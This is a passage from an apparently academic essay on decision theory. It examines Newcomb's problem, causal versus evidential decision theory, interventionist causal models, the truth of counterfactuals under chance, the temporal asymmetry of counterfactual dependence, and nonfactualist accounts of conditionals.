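The world does limit what a programmer can achieve in this way. A reader commenting on the post imagines a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on the agent's forehead, which has always matched how people choose. If a gene produces both the dot and the disposition, intervening on the disposition changes neither the dot nor the forecast. The agent then does better by taking both boxes under either intervention. The forecasts could match the choices exactly as well as before, so the difference in the advice comes from the causal facts.

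In Newcomb's problem, too, one intervention gives the value of taking one box, and the other gives the value of being disposed to take one box. Causal structure can make both values correct, so the one-boxer and the two-boxer need not disagree about any arrow in the model. They disagree about which value an agent should consider when she chooses.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the debate between CDT and EDT is misplaced, and that it turns on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Schwarz illustrates the difference with a medical example. Suppose people who take a certain substance have a disease less often, but only because they care more about their health and so exercise more. Taking the substance is then evidence of good health. But if researchers pay some people to take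 it, the correlation disappears, because being paid is not evidence of exercise. Similarly, an intervention that makes the agent take one box is not evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

On this account, both theories use the same formula with ordinary conditional probabilities. Stern (2019) argues in *Decision and Intervention* that an agent who represents herself as intervening will follow CDT, and one who does not will follow EDT. Glymour and Meek take no stand on how she should represent herself. Their proposal therefore identifies the source of the dispute but does not resolve it, although Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, reports that they concluded that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions.

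Schwarz doubts that choices are interventions in the required sense. If the disposition fully determines the choice, nothing outside the model corresponds to the researchers' payment. The agent still makes a decision, as a robot does when its program determines what it will do. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles that sometimes moved her hand towards one box would be interventions in the technical sense, but she would have no control over them, so they are not the options she is choosing between.

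He also explains a difficulty that he credits to Stern. Suppose that a smoker is certain that smoking does not affect her risk of cancer, but is unsure which of two causal hypotheses is true. On the first, her chances of intervening to smoke and of getting cancer are both 90%. On the second, both are 10%. The two events are independent under each hypothesis. She gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, so her credence in cancer is also 0.5. But conditional on her intervening to smoke, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her credence in cancer rises to 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82. An agent who uses these conditional probabilities may refuse to smoke because of a correlation that she knows she cannot exploit.

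Stern's solution is to use Lewis's formula with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. The smoker weights each hypothesis by her unconditional credence in it, so her credence in cancer is 0.5·0.9 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.5 whether she supposes that she smokes or abstains. Stern prefers this to Gibbard and Harper's use of conditionals. People dismiss the link between smoking and cancer in such a case because they cannot change their genes, and few have any opinion about the semantics of "would".

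Schwarz adds that Lewis's weights make interventions unnecessary, because they already favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Causal models are therefore a good way to state what depends on what, but the advice about what to do still comes from weighting hypotheses without treating the act as evidence for them. Horgan and other one-boxers can accept causal models while rejecting Lewis's weights.

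### Choosing the variables

The modeller's decision about which variables to include can also change the advice. If we combine the disposition and the choice in a single variable, "being a one-boxer", that variable causes the forecast and is the only place to intervene, so taking one box comes out ahead. If we leave out the disposition and draw no arrow between the choice and the forecast, taking both boxes comes out ahead. A conventionalist might conclude that the model just reflects what the modeller wanted to find.

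Some choices of variables are mistakes. Causal modellers assume that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable gives no further information about anything except its effects. This assumption, the causal Markov condition, fails if we omit the disposition, because the choice and the forecast are then correlated, but nothing in the model explains why. As Stern notes, the variables must include every common cause of two or more of them. Using the single variable "being a one-boxer" is a mistake for a different reason. If someone pushed the agent's hand towards the second box after the forecast, the choice would change but the forecast would not, and a model with this combined variable cannot represent that.

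Philosophers dispute whether such rules are enough. James Woodward developed the best-known account of causation in terms of interventions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, objects that Woodward's account of causal explanation lacks effective constraints on the choice of variables. Woodward first defined causation relative to a set of variables, then removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) suggests that this change attracted little attention because it seemed a harmless way to keep causal relations objective, and defends the relative notion he gave up.

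Woodward does not think causal claims are subjective just because the modeller's goals play a role in them. He argues that once an inquiry aims at causal explanation, the system under study determines which variables serve that aim. Gas pressure, for example, is a useful variable because it is stable enough for us to measure and manipulate, and the physics of gases explains why. This plausibly explains how scientists can choose variables well even if there is no single correct set.

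Suppose that one kind of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it. "If this patient's total cholesterol were lower, her risk would be lower" then has no definite truth value, because it depends on which kind falls. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* treats total cholesterol as unsuitable as a cause for this reason. The paper lists Woodward among those who restrict the choice of causal variables because interventions on some variables give misleading information.

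The same test raises a problem for intervening on the agent's disposition, because the intervention could come before or after the forecast. The predictor reads the disposition she has before the forecast. If a surgeon changed it afterwards, her choice would change, but the contents of the opaque box would not. A more detailed model would therefore include an earlier and a later disposition, and only an intervention on the earlier one favours taking one box. This helps the two-boxer, since the agent can no more influence her earlier disposition than she can influence the forecast. But a one-boxer can accept this model and still deny that an agent should compare only interventions on variables she can influence.

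### How an untossed coin would have landed

The model represents the predictor's reliability as a probability. When we intervene on the earlier disposition, we learn that the million would have a 99% chance of being there, but this leaves open whether there is a further fact about whether it would be there. The same question arises about whether a coin that nobody tosses would have landed heads.

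In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek discusses two stories by Stalnaker. In one, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see the result. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the other story, the thief takes the coin before they can toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thought we will say that neither conditional is true unless some fact makes one of them true.

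The principle at stake is conditional excluded middle, which states that for any A and C, either A □→ C or A □→ ¬C is true. Stalnaker accepted it but could still decline to side with either brother, because he regarded such cases as vague, like that of Bizet and Verdi. Hájek thinks both brothers are wrong, and that their mistake is worse than insisting that a bluish-green car is definitely blue. In his view, the coin has a chance of landing heads and a chance of landing tails, and anyone who looks for something more misunderstands chance.

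Defenders of counterfacts hold that it is a basic fact that the coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, and that no other fact explains it. On this view, conditional excluded middle holds without vagueness, and someone who gives each conditional a credence of 50% is uncertain which fact obtains. Hájek replies that if a further fact steered the toss one way, the toss would not be a matter of chance.

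This reply seems too quick. If somebody will toss a coin tomorrow and it will land heads, that truth does not affect how the coin lands, and the toss can still be a matter of chance. A counterfact need not affect anything either. Hájek has a stronger argument when he contrasts actual and counterfactual tosses. After an actual toss, the result shows who was right, but there is no such event for a counterfact to describe. Defenders of counterfacts have to accept truths that nothing else in the world accounts for and that nobody could discover.

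### Whether most counterfactuals are false

Hájek extends his view from coins to almost everything. He argues that, according to quantum mechanics, nearly every ordinary process has some chance of an extraordinary result. A billiard ball could tunnel through the ball it strikes, and a person who jumps has a minute chance of not coming down. On his view, any chance of a different result makes a counterfactual false, which he sums up as "chanciness undermines wouldiness". If so, "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, along with most of the other counterfactuals people assert.

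Hájek argues that even a very high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would occur. His example is a coin that has a chance of 0.999999 of landing heads. If that chance is high enough to make it true that the coin would land heads if someone tossed it, then in a series of 100 million tosses, the first toss would land heads, the second would land heads, and so on to the last. According to a principle called agglomeration, if B would be true given A, and C would be true given A, then B and C would both be true given A. It follows that every toss would land heads. Yet we should expect about 100 tails, and the chance of none is roughly 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The chance of at least one tail is therefore well above 0.999999, so by the same standard the coin would not land heads every time, which contradicts the earlier result.

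A higher threshold only requires more tosses. We must give up either agglomeration or the idea that a high chance is sufficient. Hájek gives up the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hannes Leitgeb counts a counterfactual as true when the chance is high enough, and agglomeration fails on his view.

Other replies concern the word "might". If I were in my office, there would be a tiny chance of all the air tunnelling out of it. So it seems that the air might tunnel out, which conflicts with the claim that I would breathe normally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to resist:

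- Karen Lewis argues that in ordinary conversation we exclude such remote possibilities as irrelevant, so it is true that I would breathe normally. Critics answer that the chance does not disappear when we ignore it. She must deny either that there would be such a chance or that it implies that the air might escape.
- H. Orri Stefánsson uses counterfacts to argue that the two claims are compatible. It may be a fact that I would breathe normally, and the chance of suffocating only prevents me from knowing it.
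- Alexander Kocurek argues that the "would" and "might" claims cannot both be settled as true. If he is right, Hájek has shown that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled, which is weaker than showing that they are false.

Hájek thinks most of the counterfactuals people assert are false but still acceptable to assert, much as a rough figure can be good enough for the purpose at hand, so he does not want people to stop using them. This makes his conclusion less alarming for conversation, but it is more awkward for a decision theory that multiplies utilities by credences in counterfactuals, because an agent convinced by Hájek should have almost no credence in most of them.

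### Betting on chances

The coin with a chance of 0.999999 of landing heads shows what such an agent should use instead. Suppose that someone will toss it only if she accepts a bet, which pays her $1 on heads and costs her $2,000,000 on tails. If a high chance is sufficient for a true counterfactual, she can be certain that she would win a dollar. Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives the bet a utility of 1, and she should accept. If Hájek is right that both conditionals are false, the formula gives it a utility of 0, so she may accept or decline. Using the chances, she calculates:

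0.999999·1 + 0.000001·(−2,000,000) = −1.000001

She should decline. If there are counterfacts, her credences in them should match the chances, and Gibbard and Harper's formula also gives −1.000001. Believing in counterfacts therefore makes no difference to what she does, which removes one practical reason for believing in them.

She does not have to know the chance either. Suppose she thinks another coin is equally likely to be fair or to have an 80% chance of heads, and someone offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. If the coin is fair, the bet is worth 0.5·10 − 0.5·8 = $1. If it is biased, the bet is worth 0.8·10 − 0.2·8 = $6.40. The average is $3.70, so she should accept, although there may be no fact about how the coin would land if she did.

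Facts about chance are objective enough for a realist, but chances change over time, so a theory has to specify which ones matter. On a typical analysis, "if A were the case, the chance of C would be x" is true if and only if C had a chance of x, given A, shortly before something settled whether A was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "shortly before" is hard to make precise and the analysis is hard to apply to a supposition with no date, such as that cats could talk.

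In Newcomb's problem, which act has the higher expected payoff can depend on the time at which the chances are assessed. If the agent's disposition determines her choice, her act is settled before the predictor makes the forecast. Shortly before she acquired the disposition, the million had a 99% chance of being in the box given that she would take one box, and a 1% chance given that she would take both. Using these chances, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A two-boxer will want to use the chances just before the choice, when the contents of the box are settled. But one of the two acts then has no chance of happening, so the chance of the million given that act is undefined under the usual definition, which divides by the chance of the act.

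If random fluctuations in her muscles left a tiny chance of either act until the last moment, nothing would settle her choice before the forecast. The analysis would then use the chances just before she acts, which favour taking both boxes. It would be strange if the right choice depended on whether such fluctuations were possible.

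## Why the past is held fixed: physics or the agent's standpoint

A two-boxer who uses the chances just before the choice treats the contents of the box as settled and her own act as open. Nearly everyone treats the past as settled, but the fundamental laws of physics offer little support for this. Almost any process they allow could also run in reverse, with every particle retracing its path. If the laws are deterministic, the present fixes the past as firmly as it fixes the future. A realist who thinks the past does not depend on what we do must therefore find another physical basis for the difference between past and future, while a perspectivalist looks for the basis in the position of the person deciding.

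### The traces an event leaves

Lewis's priorities hold the past fixed only if rejoining our history takes a much bigger miracle than leaving it. He explained this difference by the number of traces that events leave. He defined a "determinant" of a fact as a set of conditions at one time that, together with the laws, is just enough to guarantee the fact. Most events have few determinants at any earlier time. Even the death of someone whose heart is pierced by two bullets at once, which is an unusual case, has only two.

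Lewis thought that later facts, by contrast, determine an event many times over. If Nixon never presses the button, the consequences include the clean button, the silent tape, his memories and the light leaving the window, and very many separate combinations of such facts each guarantee that he did not press it. A world where he presses it can diverge from ours by breaking the few links that led to his restraint, but to rejoin ours it must break all the links from those later facts to his restraint.

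Lewis took a simpler example from Karl Popper. When a wave spreads outwards from a point, every small piece of it is enough to determine what happened at the source. The laws of physics also allow a wave that contracts from infinity onto a point, but we never see one. Lewis stressed that this pattern is contingent and may hold only in our part of the universe. He also regretted that he could not connect it with entropy. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside, and it rises when, for example, milk mixes into coffee.

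### Gretta's egg

The connection with entropy turns out to undermine Lewis's explanation, as Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. On the standard reading, if she had not cracked it, there would have been no cooked egg in the pan at 8:05. Lewis gets this result only if no small miracle after 8:00 could join a past without the cracking to the actual future. Elga constructs such a miracle, assuming for simplicity that the laws are Newton's:

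1. Take the state of the world at 8:05 and reverse the velocity of every particle. The laws now run the last five minutes backwards. The egg gives up its heat and uncooks, while vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it.
2. This feat needs extremely fine coordination. Of all the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny proportion lead to it. They lie in scattered specks and thin strands among arrangements in which the egg just sits there and cools.
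3. Moving a few molecules in the pan is therefore enough to prevent it. They knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form.
4. Now return to the actual state at 8:05, with its normal velocities. Make the corresponding change to a few molecules and use the laws to work out what came before. In the resulting past, nobody cracked the egg.
5. Join this past to the actual future. The world that results contains one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards.

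In this world's past, the egg began as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan and became fresher by rotting in reverse. Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing so, but the memory and the tape both came about through equally strange coincidences. Lewis had assumed that a world without the cracking would also lack the traces of it, so a miracle would have to produce them all at once. But the laws allow false traces to form gradually, so the traces do not guarantee that the event took place.

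So by Lewis's priorities, we have no reason to think that the closest world shares our past. In the world Elga describes, there is still a cooked egg in the pan at 8:05. If that world counts as at least as close as the worlds that share our past, the ordinary conditional about Gretta is not true.

Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, accepts the example but calls it a special case, because its antecedent says that an event did not happen. Changing a few molecules afterwards can more easily disrupt a finely coordinated process than produce a particular event, such as Nixon's pressing the button. This limits the objection, but not enough to help a decision theorist, since agents often compare doing something with not doing it. Pruss also thinks that Lewis's asymmetry comes largely from the questions people ask. We usually suppose things that some local change in the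 past could have brought about, so a small miracle before the event is always available. If he is right, Lewis's explanation depends on the habits of thought it was meant to explain.

### A low-entropy beginning

Entropy was very low at the beginning of our universe and has been rising since, which makes Gretta's false past so strange. David Albert, in *Time and Chance* (2000), and Barry Loewer, in later papers, build on this fact. To the dynamical laws they add the Past Hypothesis, which states that the universe began in a particular condition of very low entropy, and a uniform probability distribution over the microscopic states compatible with that condition.

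To evaluate a decision, we keep the present state of the world as it appears on a large scale, apart from the decision itself, and suppose that the agent decides differently. In Loewer's version, the chance that C would be the case if she made decision D is

P(C | D and M)

where M is the large-scale state of the world at the time, and P already takes account of the laws and the low-entropy beginning. In Gretta's kitchen, a past full of eggs that unrot has almost no probability, because it does not fit such a beginning.

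Albert uses billiard balls to show why a known beginning makes the past less sensitive than the future. Suppose a ball is at rest now, and we know it was moving ten seconds ago. If only collisions can stop it, it must have hit something in between, wherever the other balls are now. But whether it will collide with anything in the next ten seconds depends on the positions and velocities of all the others. Similarly, records in the present state M, together with the low-entropy beginning, make most of the large-scale past nearly certain whatever the agent decides, while a slight difference in her brain can greatly change the future. In Newcomb's problem, the money in the opaque box is part of M, so this account favours taking both boxes.

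But the account does not hold the past entirely fixed. It holds the laws fixed, so if the agent had decided differently, the microscopic past would have been different. Large-scale past events can also vary with a decision when the decision is the only record of them. Mathias Frisch imagines a pianist who knows a piece well but has lost track of whether he is playing a repeated passage for the first or second time. His decision to play the second ending is a reliable sign that he has already played the first. If M contains no other record of this, then according to the formula, whether he has already played the first ending depends on his present decision.

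Albert and Loewer reply that such influence gives nobody control over the past, because people cannot use it to get what they want. This is convincing for differences in the positions of particles, which no agent could predict or use. The pianist, though, could know about the correlation and want to have played the passage already. It would be odd to advise him to play the second ending for that reason, but the formula does not explain why. If the explanation is that an agent cannot use a decision as evidence in this way while he is making it, the physical account is incomplete without a theory of deliberation.

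Pruss raises a different worry about a similar theory by Douglas Kutach, which is limited to worlds that begin with low entropy. Pruss objects that we would make this restriction only if we already believed that the beginning does not depend on what happens now, so the restriction already assumes the asymmetry. Albert and Loewer can answer that they count the Past Hypothesis as a law, so we can hold it fixed for the same reason as the other laws, without first deciding which counterfactuals are true.

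### Conditionals that run both ways

These explanations assume that counterfactuals about the past behave differently from those about the future. Bennett (1984) denied this in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*. On his theory, we evaluate A □→ C by taking the worlds where A is true and no actual law is broken, and finding the ones closest to ours at the time of A. We then use the laws to work out what happens before and after that time, and see whether C is true. The theory implies, for instance, that if Adlai Stevenson had been president of the United States in February 1953, he would have won the 1952 election. Lewis must also accept this conditional, because a small miracle that made Stevenson president would have to come before the election.

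Lewis treated backtracking counterfactuals separately partly because of stories like the quarrel between Jim and Jack, which seems to support opposite conclusions about whether Jack would help if Jim asked. Bennett thinks the direction of time has nothing to do with this conflict. We conclude that Jack would refuse if we hold his anger fixed and ignore Jim's pride, and that he would help if we do the reverse. If we hold both fixed, the closest world in which Jim asks is probably one where Jim has forgotten the quarrel or Jack remembers one that never happened, and Jack refuses.

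Pruss used Elga's egg example to argue against Bennett's theory. Suppose an egg has fallen and broken. If its largest piece of shell had landed a quarter of an inch away, the shell would surely still have come from an egg. But the world that is closest at that moment differs from ours only in the position of that piece. If we run the laws backwards from there, the pieces never reassemble, so on Bennett's theory the shell would not have come from an egg. In a note added to the paper in 2011, Bennett called the theory "certainly false".

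Tomkow and Vihvelin still defend it in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*. They distinguish the claim that the past would have been exactly the same from the claim that it would have been different in no very specific way. Lewis needs the second claim for the short period between the miracle and the act, when the match moves towards the box. They accuse him of supporting it with an argument for the first claim. The accusation seems too strong, because overdetermination makes it hard for a world to rejoin our history but does not prevent it from leaving our history a little before the act. Their distinction does explain why people often answer "Would yesterday have been different?" with "Perhaps, but I can't say how."

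Even if Bennett's theory were correct, it would probably not lead an agent to take one box. At the moment of choice, the million is either in the box or not, so the closest world at that moment in which she acts differently seems to have the same money in the box. Working backwards from that world, we would find that the predictor had made a mistake. An agent can therefore allow the past to vary and still take both boxes, as long as she holds the present contents fixed. Bennett also did not think that a true backward conditional gives anyone influence over the past, and he admitted he could not explain why we regard the past as closed and the future as open.

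### The standpoint of someone deciding

In "General Propositions and Causality", written in 1929, Frank Ramsey suggested an explanation of why we hold the past fixed. He thought the truth behind saying that the present affects the future but not the past is that a person's possible choices are, for her, irrelevant to any past event. Other people can treat her choice as a sign of what came before, and so can she afterwards, but while she is choosing, she treats it as "the only ultimate contingency".

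Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A colleague who sees her carrying it may infer that she heard a forecast of rain. She would be foolish to settle whether she heard one by deciding to take the umbrella. She can consult her memory, and if she did hear the forecast, it is already among her reasons.

This works when the agent already has whatever evidence her choice would give others about the past, but in Newcomb's problem she does not. She may know all her own reasons and still be unsure what the predictor did, and her choice is evidence about it. Ramsey's remarks therefore explain why people normally ignore the past when they compare acts, but do not show that the agent should ignore the prediction.

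Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed the idea into a theory of causation in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). They held that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. The means is effective if it makes B more likely, supposing the agent brings about A as a free act, without A's usual history. A falling barometer, for example, is a sign of a storm but not a cause of one, because someone who pushed the needle down would not make a storm more likely.

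One objection is that "bringing about" is itself a causal notion, so the definition is circular. Menzies and Price replied that people learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, before they have a general concept of causation. They compared this to explaining "red" in terms of looking red, which works because people can learn what looks red from examples. But a child who reaches for a cup experiences an intention and then a movement, and it is not clear that this experience alone can teach the child the difference between an intention causing a movement and merely preceding it. Supposing that the act lacks its usual history also seems to mean supposing that it lacks its usual causes. The circularity therefore matters if the theory is meant to reduce causation to something else, but matters less if it is meant to explain why creatures who act came to think of causes as running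 from past to future.

Another objection is that causes would depend on us. Earthquakes had causes long before there were agents, and nobody can move a tectonic plate. Menzies and Price answered that such events resemble others that people can bring about, for example in small models of the process. We can also apply our standard for causes to a world without agents, just as people who call distant rocks red apply a standard based on human vision to places without humans.

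Price later applied the comparison mainly to the direction of causation. Creatures in a region of the universe where entropy falls in the direction we call the future would remember what we call later events and deliberate about what we call earlier ones, and they would say that causes run the opposite way. Price thinks that neither they nor we would be wrong, since both could agree on which events go together and on every physical law. On this view, physics provides no direction of influence independent of an agent's standpoint, but the rise of entropy does explain why there are creatures that remember one direction in time and plan for the other, and why those directions are the same for all the agents we know.

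Alison Fernandes's *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* (2017) gives agents a smaller role. She identifies causal relations with the evidential relations that people need when they decide on one thing in order to get another. If a person deliberates properly and decides on A for the sake of B, her decision should be good evidence of B. Because deliberation comes before the decision, what she considers while deliberating normally removes the evidence that the decision would otherwise give about earlier events, much as in the tickle defence of EDT. These relations can hold whether or not anyone uses them, so the account is a better answer to the charge that causes depend on us. It still has to deal with cases where the decision remains evidence about the past however well the agent deliberates.

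### Price's dilemma

In 1954, Michael Dummett imagined discovering that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill. He keeps this up for months, and no investigation finds an ordinary explanation. Dummett concluded that it would be rational to go on saying "Click!".

Price and Liu's *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (2018) adds a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the story into a version of Newcomb's problem. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, and either way the man saves tuppence by keeping quiet. But people who pay the tuppence get no bills. If saying "Click!" causes the envelope not to contain a bill, he should pay even under CDT. In 1954 Dummett called the relation "quasi-causal", because he thought real causes could not come after their effects, but by 1964 he was willing to speak of backward causation.

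A causalist who wants to deny this needs some way to tell what causes what, and Price and Liu argue that each way of doing so has a problem. If she appeals to something other than rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects, she must explain why an agent should respect that rule when people who ignore it do better. If she instead says that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means to an end, she cannot use causation to show that paying is irrational, because the two sides already disagree about whether paying is rational.

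The causalist cannot escape the problem by turning to counterfactuals. She will say that if Dummett had kept quiet, there would still have been no bill and he would have saved tuppence. Her opponent can answer that there would have been a bill. Dummett thought ordinary usage might favour the causalist's conditional, but that this was only a fact about how people use conditionals. For Price and Liu, the conditional is as much in dispute as the cause, so the causalist faces the same choice between two unattractive answers.

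They recommend tying causation to rational choice and accepting the result. One can say, as Dummett did in 1964, that causation is unusual in these cases, so CDT agrees with EDT that the agent should take one box. Or one can keep the normal view of causation and say that CDT has exceptions, in which an agent should follow EDT. The agent takes one box either way, and the two options differ only in how we use the word "cause".

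For an evidentialist, not every correlation is a good basis for action. In the smoking gene case, she can learn from a causalist that giving up smoking would not make cancer less likely, and go on smoking. But she asks the causalist to show this without relying on disputed causal claims, and in Newcomb's problem everyone agrees that those who take one box get rich.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, supports this proposal with a comparison to chance. Lewis held that a rational agent's credences should normally match the chances, a rule he called the Principal Principle. He made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as a crystal ball that reveals how a fair coin will land. Ned Hall would say that the crystal ball shows the chances to be unusual. But both think someone who sees tails in a reliable crystal ball should not bet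 on heads at even odds. Price thinks a two-boxer makes the same mistake as someone who takes that bet.

He describes a bet to show the tension in Lewis's views. God offers an agent these payoffs on a fair coin, and Satan truthfully tells her that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when she bets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

If she goes by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and tails $25. If she goes by Satan's information, heads is worth 0.01·100 = $1 and tails 0.99·50 = $49.50. Lewis's exception for inadmissible evidence favours tails. But suppose she may also decline to bet. Satan has told her only how the coin lands if she bets, so the information is conditional on her act, and Lewis's formula for CDT excludes the evidence that acts provide. On a natural way of applying the formula, she should now bet on heads.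 It would be strange if the option to refuse a free bet changed which side she should take.

Lewis said his theory was not meant for agents who believe they have foreknowledge of chance events. Price finds this unsatisfactory because some of these cases are versions of Newcomb's problem, which is where the two theories disagree.

### What a causalist can say

I think a causalist's best answer is to say what she wants from a criterion of causation and why an agent should care about it. Suppose a well-informed friend wants the agent to have as much money as possible. If he can see how the coin will land, then about 99% of the time he will tell her to bet on tails. If he can see into the opaque box, he will always tell her to take both boxes. A causalist can therefore follow Satan's information about the coin and still take both boxes. In each case she is guided by what someone who knew more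 would advise, so she is not like the person who ignores the crystal ball. Lewis's formula must be revised somewhat for cases of foreknowledge, but it need not be replaced by EDT.

Price and Liu could object that the friend's advice is good only if the envelopes' contents do not depend on the choice, which is the point in dispute. If saying "Click!" kept bills out of envelopes, a friend who looked inside and advised silence might be giving bad advice. People could test this, without first deciding what is rational, by looking inside the envelopes and trying to say "Click!" whenever they saw a bill. If they succeeded, saying the word would not be enough to keep bills away. If something always stopped them, a causalist would have a reason to take backward causation seriously and to pay the tuppence.

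The test concerns whether people can change one thing by changing another, so it is clearly connected with choice. It doesn't assume that causes come before their effects or define causes as whatever it is rational to use. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, someone who saw a million in the box could presumably still take both boxes, and someone who saw nothing in it could still take only one.

A one-boxer can accept the result and deny that it matters to her. She has not looked, and among people who have not looked, those who take one box nearly always get the million dollars. She would even follow the friend's advice if she heard it, since her choice would then tell her nothing new about the box. But she would rather not hear it, because if the predictor foresees that people who hear it will take both boxes, they usually find the opaque one empty. A causalist thinks it makes no sense to avoid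 free and accurate information about what is already in the box, while a one-boxer sees avoiding it as a way to get the million.

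## Supposing an act without believing a counterfactual fact

Nonfactualists deny that there is a fact about what the agent would get by taking one box, although philosophers who argue about the question usually assume there is one. On their view, someone who says "if I had struck the match, it would have lit" supposes that she struck the match and expresses her confidence, under that supposition, that it lit. She does not describe a merely possible match or a hidden feature of the actual one. If nonfactualists are right, an agent can compare acts by supposing each in turn, without any beliefs about counterfactual facts.

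### Prior conditional probability

Ernest Adams, who devised the pair of sentences about Oswald, first developed this view for indicatives. He held that a person's confidence in "if A, C" is the conditional probability she gives to C on A, and he set aside the question of whether the sentence is true. The rule cannot work unchanged for counterfactuals, because people often use them when they are certain that A is false, and P(C | A) is then undefined. In *The Logic of Conditionals* (1975), Adams therefore looked to the past:

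confidence now in A □→ C = Pₜ(C | A)

where t is an earlier time at which A was still possible.

Edgington (2008) defends a version of this rule in *Counterfactuals* by comparing what people say before and after a choice. A doctor is about 90% sure that an operation will cure Fred if he has it. After Fred declines, the doctor can say, with no new information, that it is very likely that the operation would have cured him. Edgington thinks the same conditional probability measures the doctor's confidence both times.

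The rule also explains why Adams's sentences about Oswald differ. We judge the indicative by what we believe now, and the counterfactual by how likely it was in 1963 that anyone else would kill Kennedy if Oswald didn't. A person can also accept the counterfactual and doubt the indicative. They can be confident that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, no one else would have, while doubting that if Oswald didn't kill him, no one else did. As Edgington points out, theories that treat the counterfactual as a stronger claim than the indicative can explain only one of these differences.

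The earlier probability need not have been anyone's opinion at the time. People can say that an event was likely although they did not realise it, and they can discuss the dinosaurs' chances of survival. A man who invested with a swindler will now say that he thought he was likely to make a fortune, not that he was. Edgington holds that the speaker endorses the earlier probability as the right one, and that it is often an objective chance.

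Her main argument against truth conditions concerns moderate uncertainty. Suppose a bag contains ten red balls, nine of them with a black spot, and you don't pick any. It seems right to be 90% confident that if you had picked a red ball, it would have had a spot. But on Lewis's account, this counterfactual is true only if the ball has a spot in all the closest worlds where you pick a red one. In some of those worlds you pick the plain ball, so anyone who knows what is in the bag should be certain that the counterfactual is false. Determinism does not help, because supposing that you picked a red ball leaves open how your hand moved.

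Lewis could say that the 90% is part of the conditional's content, so that the doctor means there would have been a 90% chance of a cure. Edgington answers that the doctor may think the chance would have been very low if the operation had gone in certain ways, so it need not be 90% in every relevant world. Her objection is less damaging to Lewis in decision theory, where he already averages over hypotheses about the chances.

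Edgington also rejects the idea that a high enough chance makes a counterfactual true, which Bennett considered and Leitgeb (2012) later defended. On that view, if the threshold is 99% and you know the chance is exactly 99%, you should be certain of the conditional, even though you are only 99% sure that C would have happened. If you know the chance is 90%, you should reject the conditional outright. A patient's chances also change, so "if she had had the operation on Friday, she would have survived" could be true by Monday's chances and false by Tuesday's.

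The philosopher Isaac Levi started from what a person fully believes now, not from an earlier time. To suppose something she believes to be false, she first gives up just enough of her beliefs to make it an open question, then adds it and sees what follows. In Goodman's example, she believes that the match was dry, that dry matches light when struck, and that this one did not light. Together these beliefs imply that nobody struck it, so she must give up at least one of them before she can treat striking it as possible. She should give up whatever loses the least information that she values, and she may value a generalisation for how much it explains. On Levi's view, two people with the same beliefs can therefore accept different counterfactuals because they value information differently, without either of them missing a fact.

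### Lewis's triviality results

Stalnaker had hoped that conditionals could be true or false and still be tied to conditional probability. He proposed that an indicative conditional, written A → C, expresses a proposition whose probability always equals P(C | A). In Lewis's *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976), he proved that this is impossible except in trivial cases. Suppose the equation holds for any credences a person might have, including those she would have after learning something, and suppose that A leaves C open. Then:

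1. If she learned C, she would be certain of C given A, so P(A → C | C) = 1.
2. If she learned ¬C, she would be certain that C is false given A, so P(A → C | ¬C) = 0.
3. Averaging the two cases, P(A → C) = 1·P(C) + 0·P(¬C) = P(C).
4. By the original equation, P(A → C) = P(C | A), so P(C | A) = P(C).

It follows that A could never be evidence for or against C, which is absurd. For example, learning that a fair die landed on an even number raises the probability that it landed on six from 1/6 to 1/3. Lewis (1986) extended the proof in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* to people who can learn only certain kinds of evidence and people whose evidence never makes them completely certain.

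The proof does not apply to Adams's view because it treats the conditional as a proposition that obeys the ordinary laws of probability. If confidence in a conditional is a conditional probability, and no proposition always has that probability, it is natural to conclude that believing a conditional is not believing a proposition. Edgington (1986) argued that for any proposed truth condition, there are situations in which a person would accept that the condition holds but not accept the conditional, or the reverse. She later compared "if" with "most". "Most swans are white" is about the proportion of swans that are white, and there is no property X that lets us restate it as "most things are X".

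The results do not force this conclusion, however. Lewis noted that they do not affect theories on which a conditional expresses different propositions for people with different beliefs. *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (Bacon 2014) shows that a version of Stalnaker's equation is consistent if the proposition a conditional expresses can vary with the evidence salient in a context. Lewis kept truth conditions for indicatives and used conditional probability only to explain when people may assert them.

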